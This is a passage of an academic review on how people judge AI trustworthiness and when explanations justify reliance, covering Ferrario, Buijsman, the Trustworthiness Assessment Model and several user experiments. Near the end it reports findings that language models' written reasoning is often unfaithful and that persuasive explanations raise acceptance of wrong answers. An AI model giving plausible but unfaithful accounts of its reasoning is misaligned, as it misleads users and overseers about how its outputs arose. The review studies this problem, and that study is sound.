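Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, later proposed an externalist account of when credences, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, are justified. A credence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if a reliable assessment process caused it. A reliable process mostly yields credences close to the objective probability that the system is trustworthy. Suppose this probability is 0.88 and a physician's credence is 0.9. The credence is close,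 but it is justified only if the physician's way of assessing systems usually gets this close. The physician need not know that it does. Since users can rarely test a system's security or inspect its training data, Ferrario suggests that they use certification labels, audits and other users' assessments.

On this view, whether explanations help to justify belief is an empirical question. They do if people who use them arrive at credences closer to the truth. Kästner and colleagues can call their point purely theoretical only because they are internalists. One difficulty with Ferrario's account is that nobody knows the objective probabilities, which Ferrario introduces mainly for theoretical purposes. Another is that the account shares the known limitations of externalism. For example, a physician with a dependable habit of following labels could be justified in trusting them without being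 able to give a patient any reason for doing so.

### What explanations add to a good record

Kästner and colleagues' best reply is that a test record justifies belief only under certain conditions, which explanations can help people check. Jacovi and colleagues list several. The test cases must resemble those the system will be used on, circumstances must not change much afterwards, and the measure of success must capture what people want from the system. The dermatologist's explanation bears on the first condition. If the system judges lesions by something in the background of the picture, its test results may not carry over to a clinic that takes its pictures differently. Clause (a) is about the context of use, so the explanation provides relevant evidence that the accuracy figure alone does not.

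The measure of success can also be wrong. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from images of their faces, which might do well on an accuracy test. Experts would still reject it because facial structure is not a reliable indicator of criminality. Computational reliabilists agree, because their idea of reliability includes expert knowledge. But applying that knowledge requires knowing what the system bases its scores on. This kind of check does not always need explanations. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose argument Buijsman also discusses, notes that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups.

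This reply supports the modest claim that explanations help, but not that they help as much as testing. An engineer who wants to satisfy clause (b) should probably publish good test results first, then add explanations where the results leave doubt and the audience knows enough to use them.

Explanations also help people contest decisions, and test results cannot replace them for this purpose. A loan applicant may accept that the bank has the facts right and still object to the reasoning behind a refusal, but the system's overall accuracy doesn't show what that reasoning was. Buijsman argues that people need reasons to contest such decisions and to correct the system that made them. Cheon (2025) likewise holds that explicability serves the warranted trust of people who receive algorithmic decisions and the autonomy of those who make them.

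Buijsman's argument is about whether it is right to use an opaque system, and he explicitly does not claim that justified belief requires explanation. His argument therefore fits clause (a) better than clause (b). For example, perhaps a lending system does not work properly unless applicants can challenge its decisions. Ferrario and Loi object that simply writing explainability into the requirements for trustworthiness begs the question. But Buijsman gives independent reasons for requiring explanations. Without them, he argues, mistakes go uncorrected and people lose control over decisions about their own lives. He concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, which does not always require explaining the AI system. A radiologist who used an opaque system only to decide which scans to read first could presumably still explain each diagnosis from the scan.

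## How people judge a system and decide when to rely on it

The 2021 definition specifies when a system is trustworthy to a person, but not how that person comes to judge it trustworthy. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) propose the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain this in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. Several of the six authors are associated with EIS, and the Volkswagen Foundation's grant paid for part of the work.

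Schlicker and colleagues adapted the model from psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another. People can't directly observe how extraverted someone is, so they go by signs such as colourful clothes or a lot of talking, and they are sometimes wrong. The researchers think people judge AI systems in much the same way.

### From a system's properties to a decision

The model starts with the system's characteristics, such as how accurate it is on particular data, what data its developers used, and which company sells it. These facts are the same for everyone, but each person has different standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements. Standards depend on people's goals and values, and on how well they could manage without the system. A novice might be content with a diagnostic program that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better than that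 unaided might demand 95%. A system's "actual trustworthiness" is how far its characteristics meet a given person's standards for a particular task at a particular time.

Two people with the same standard can get different results from the same program. Suppose both want a program that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with at least 90% accuracy. One program is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard for the person with light skin but not for the person with dark skin. If four fifths of the test images showed light skin and only the overall accuracy were published, that figure would be 92%, and the person with dark skin would wrongly conclude that the program met the standard for them.

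Since nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, people rely on cues. A cue is any observable evidence about the system, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, an explanation, a crash or a company's logo. People form their "perceived trustworthiness" of the system from these cues. In effect, they decide which of their requirements they think the system meets and which they think it fails, and leave the rest undecided.

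A person trusts a system if the ticked part of the list is large enough to pass their personal threshold. They are then willing to accept the known faults and the remaining uncertainty. People who are generally inclined to trust technology have a lower threshold. Acting on the system's output requires passing a further threshold, which rises with the risks of the situation and falls with the benefits. A doctor may trust a program and still prefer to make a dangerous diagnosis herself. Time pressure or the example of colleagues can also lead people to follow a system they don't trust.

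Schlicker and colleagues say little about how people combine cues, except that the process is complex and the order matters. An early error, for instance, seems to affect people's judgment more than the same error later. They also concede that their concepts are hard to measure. The model is therefore more useful for finding where a judgment went wrong than for predicting what anyone will conclude.

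### How this differs from the 2021 definition

Actual trustworthiness resembles clause (a) of Definition 1, which requires that the system works properly, except that what counts as working properly now depends on each person's standards. It has no counterpart to clause (b), which requires that the person would be justified in believing that the system works properly. Under the 2021 definition, the cancer detector becomes trustworthy to the oncologist when the engineer explains it to her. In the newer model, the explanation changes only her perception of the detector's trustworthiness, not its actual trustworthiness to her, unless explainability was already one of her standards.

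This is an improvement for psychologists, because they can ask how well someone's perception matches the system without first settling what justifies a belief. But it also means that people who lower their standards raise a system's actual trustworthiness, an awkward consequence that Schlicker and colleagues accept in part. Racist court software could then actually be trustworthy to a judge who didn't mind racial discrimination. Kästner and colleagues would deny that such software works properly at all. Schlicker and colleagues expect people's standards to reflect a shared understanding of trustworthiness, which is probably true of most people but doesn't rule out this judge. At best, they could say that the software remains untrustworthy to the defendants, who have their own standards.

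### Where an explanation can fail

A judgment is accurate when perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. According to Schlicker and colleagues, this depends on how relevant and available the system's cues are, and on whether the person detects and uses them. For example, the melanoma program might come with a heat map meant to show which parts of a photograph most influenced its diagnosis.

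The map is relevant only if it is a good indication of how well the program works. If the method that draws it does not reflect what the program responded to, even a neat map around the lesion is worthless as evidence. People often use irrelevant cues. For example, a human-like manner can make a system seem more trustworthy, although developers could give any system that manner regardless of its abilities.

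Even a good map doesn't help a doctor if the developers don't release it. If they do, the cue is available, but the doctor may still not detect it because the clinic's software puts it behind a faint link or because she is in too much of a hurry to open it.

Finally, she has to interpret the map correctly. If it highlights a ruler next to the lesion, she should be suspicious, but she might instead take the mere existence of a map as a sign that the manufacturer is careful. Mistakes in weighing evidence are common. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced laypeople more than the results of large-scale tests did.

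If a heat map leaves doctors' trust unchanged, an experimenter cannot tell from that result alone why. The map may be wrong, or doctors may have misread it or never opened it. The right fix depends on the cause, because training doctors to read heat maps does not help if the maps are wrong, nor do better maps if nobody opens them.

### Calibrated trust

Researchers often say that explanations should produce "calibrated" trust, but they use the term for several things. Schlicker and colleagues found three meanings:

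- a match between a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness;
- a match between some characteristic of the system, usually its accuracy, and a person's trust in it;
- correct behaviour, which means accepting the system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones.

They prefer to call a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness an accurate assessment, and they treat correct behaviour as a matter of reliance. They find the idea of matching trust to accuracy unclear. This criticism seems right, since nobody has said how much trust corresponds to an accuracy of 85%.

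They also warn that people discussing calibration can confuse accurate assessments with justified ones. An assessment is justified if the person uses the cues they have appropriately. The person with dark skin who relies on the overall figure of 92%, with no sign that it conceals a difference, makes a justified but inaccurate assessment. The patient who picks an excellent diagnostic app for its colour is right about the app but has no good reason for the choice. Clause (b) of the 2021 definition concerns justification, whereas most experiments on reliance measure something closer to accuracy. The distinction also affects who is to blame for a wrong assessment. If the relevant cue was missing, it is whoever failed to supply it, and training users would not help.

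### Labels, testimonials and a virtual doctor

Most people never test a system themselves. A developer tests it and publishes some figures, a certification body awards a label based partly on those figures, a manager buys the system because of the label, and an employee hears from a colleague that it works well. Each person's judgment becomes a cue for the next person. This saves a lot of effort, but it also passes along mistakes and the standards of whoever made the judgment. A "trustworthy AI" label from a body that required 90% accuracy overall would mislead the melanoma patient with dark skin. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want such labels to come with a summary of the standards behind them.

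Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy enough?*, used the model to study how people judge a "virtual doctor" that runs on a large language model. In 51 interviews with 65 participants, some reported no trust, some reported complete trust, and many trusted the virtual doctor only under certain conditions. The differences came from participants' standards and benchmarks, their own theories about such systems, how they weighed risks against benefits, and how they looked for and used cues. Third-party involvement in developing and testing the system also had a large influence, which is consistent with the idea that judgments pass from person to person.

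These interviews are good evidence that people judge the same kind of system in very different ways. They do not show whose judgment was accurate, and people may be unaware of some of the cues that influenced them.

### Perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance can diverge

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Langer, König and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment, partly funded by the EIS grant, that measured perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance separately. Participants imagined they were hiring trainees for an insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, they saw a preselection of applicants, supposedly made by either a colleague or an automated system, and decided whether to accept it. In rounds five to eight, the preselected applicants were mostly men, although diversity was one of the company's stated goals. Before round nine, participants read an apology and an assurance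 that the problem was solved.

The analysis covers 121 of the 211 participants. Langer and colleagues excluded the rest, mainly for misremembering who their adviser was or whether the instructions had mentioned possible errors. Nearly all of the 121 were psychology students.

In the first round, perceived trustworthiness did not differ between the two advisers, but participants clearly trusted the colleague more. Even so, they accepted the two preselections at similar rates, 85% for the colleague's and 82% for the system's. The trust ratings alone would have suggested that people prefer human advice, when the acceptance rates suggested that they don't care. The trustworthiness scores were also misleading because they averaged ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence. Participants thought the system less able than the colleague but more objective and unbiased, and these differences cancelled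 out in the average.

When the preselections became biased, perceived trustworthiness and trust fell more for the colleague than for the system, the opposite of what Langer and colleagues had predicted. Acceptance fell about equally, from 73% to 27% for the colleague and from 69% to 28% for the system. Participants could see the lists of men for themselves, which may be why they rejected them whatever they thought of the adviser. A judge given a single risk score sees no such pattern, so a belief that machines are unbiased could do much more damage in that setting.

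Across all rounds of the experiment, participants who trusted their adviser more also accepted more preselections (a correlation of 0.41), so the results do not show that trust is irrelevant to reliance. With about 60 people per adviser and a yes-or-no answer, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in acceptance. The measures of trust and reliance also overlap a little, since one of the two trust questions asked whether participants would "strongly rely" on the adviser.

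The trust questionnaire that researchers in the field use most was designed to yield a single score from its 12 items. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) asked 1,485 people to rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems on it. Two scores, one for trust and one for distrust, fitted the ratings much better than one. This supports the view that distrust is more than a low level of trust, which Visser and colleagues favoured but few had tested.

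### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A person who has judged a system correctly still has to decide whether to rely on each output. If a program is right 95% of the time, the user has to notice the other 5%. An explanation helps if it leads people to accept more of the right answers without accepting more of the wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers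 when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the twelve explanations for incorrect answers did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people cannot check a language model's answer. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

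| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

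Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments, which argue both for and against the answer, help them tell the difference. But in their data, people who read the traces accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, accepted more right ones, and judged answers correctly as often as the two-sided group. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group without explanations did worst, at 47%. Two-sided arguments look promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

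*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In one of its three experiments, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. When they saw only the system's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong ones with the right solution. When they also read an explanation by the language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was then 72.5%, higher than the AI system's own, compared with 55.5% when they read explanations by human experts.

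Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The gain in accuracy is still large. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of support, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed this gain.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with abstract visual puzzles. In a staged experiment, 27 people solved 37% of the puzzles alone, 50% after seeing the AI system's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence, however, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In a further comparison with 20 people per group, those who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, while those who saw the system's probabilities for each option corrected 38%. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically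 significant, and the answers did not all come from the same AI model.

These results make some sense if explanations help people reject wrong answers mainly when they can check the explanation. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the text of a logic question line by line. Matching a verbal description to an abstract pattern is harder, and Palod and colleagues chose exam problems that their participants could not verify. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources gave people something to check. But nobody directly varied how checkable the explanations were, so this is a hypothesis. It also cannot fully explain how people judge answers. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people found a clearer display of a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems more useful and easier to use, yet they judged its answers no more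 accurately and trusted it no more.

The error rates in these experiments are also artificial, because Palod and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI system got 40% or 50% of them wrong. A much more accurate system would give people fewer wrong answers to catch and probably less reason to look for them.

### Whether an explanation shows how the answer came about

An explanation can help someone judge an answer without accurately describing how the model produced it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) and its faithfulness (how closely it reflects what the model did). Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assume that the explanations in their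 study were faithful, because they gave reasons why an answer was correct, which need not be the reasons the model produced it.

Palod and colleagues cite several studies, including Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful. They also cite evidence that correct reasoning is only loosely related to correct answers. Users of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of this written reasoning. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness, and part of Sun's thesis examines whether the existing measures are reliable.

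People do not seem to notice the difference between an argument for an answer and a record of how the AI reached it. Participants in the exam experiment said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning traces. But a different language model wrote those arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

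Whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for checking a single exam answer, because a valid derivation is a good reason to accept the answer, whoever wrote it. Faithfulness does matter for judging the system itself, because an unfaithful explanation is not a relevant cue to how the system works. For example, the court software's explanation leaves out race, so a judge who checked every remark in it and found them all true would still not learn that the software was racist.
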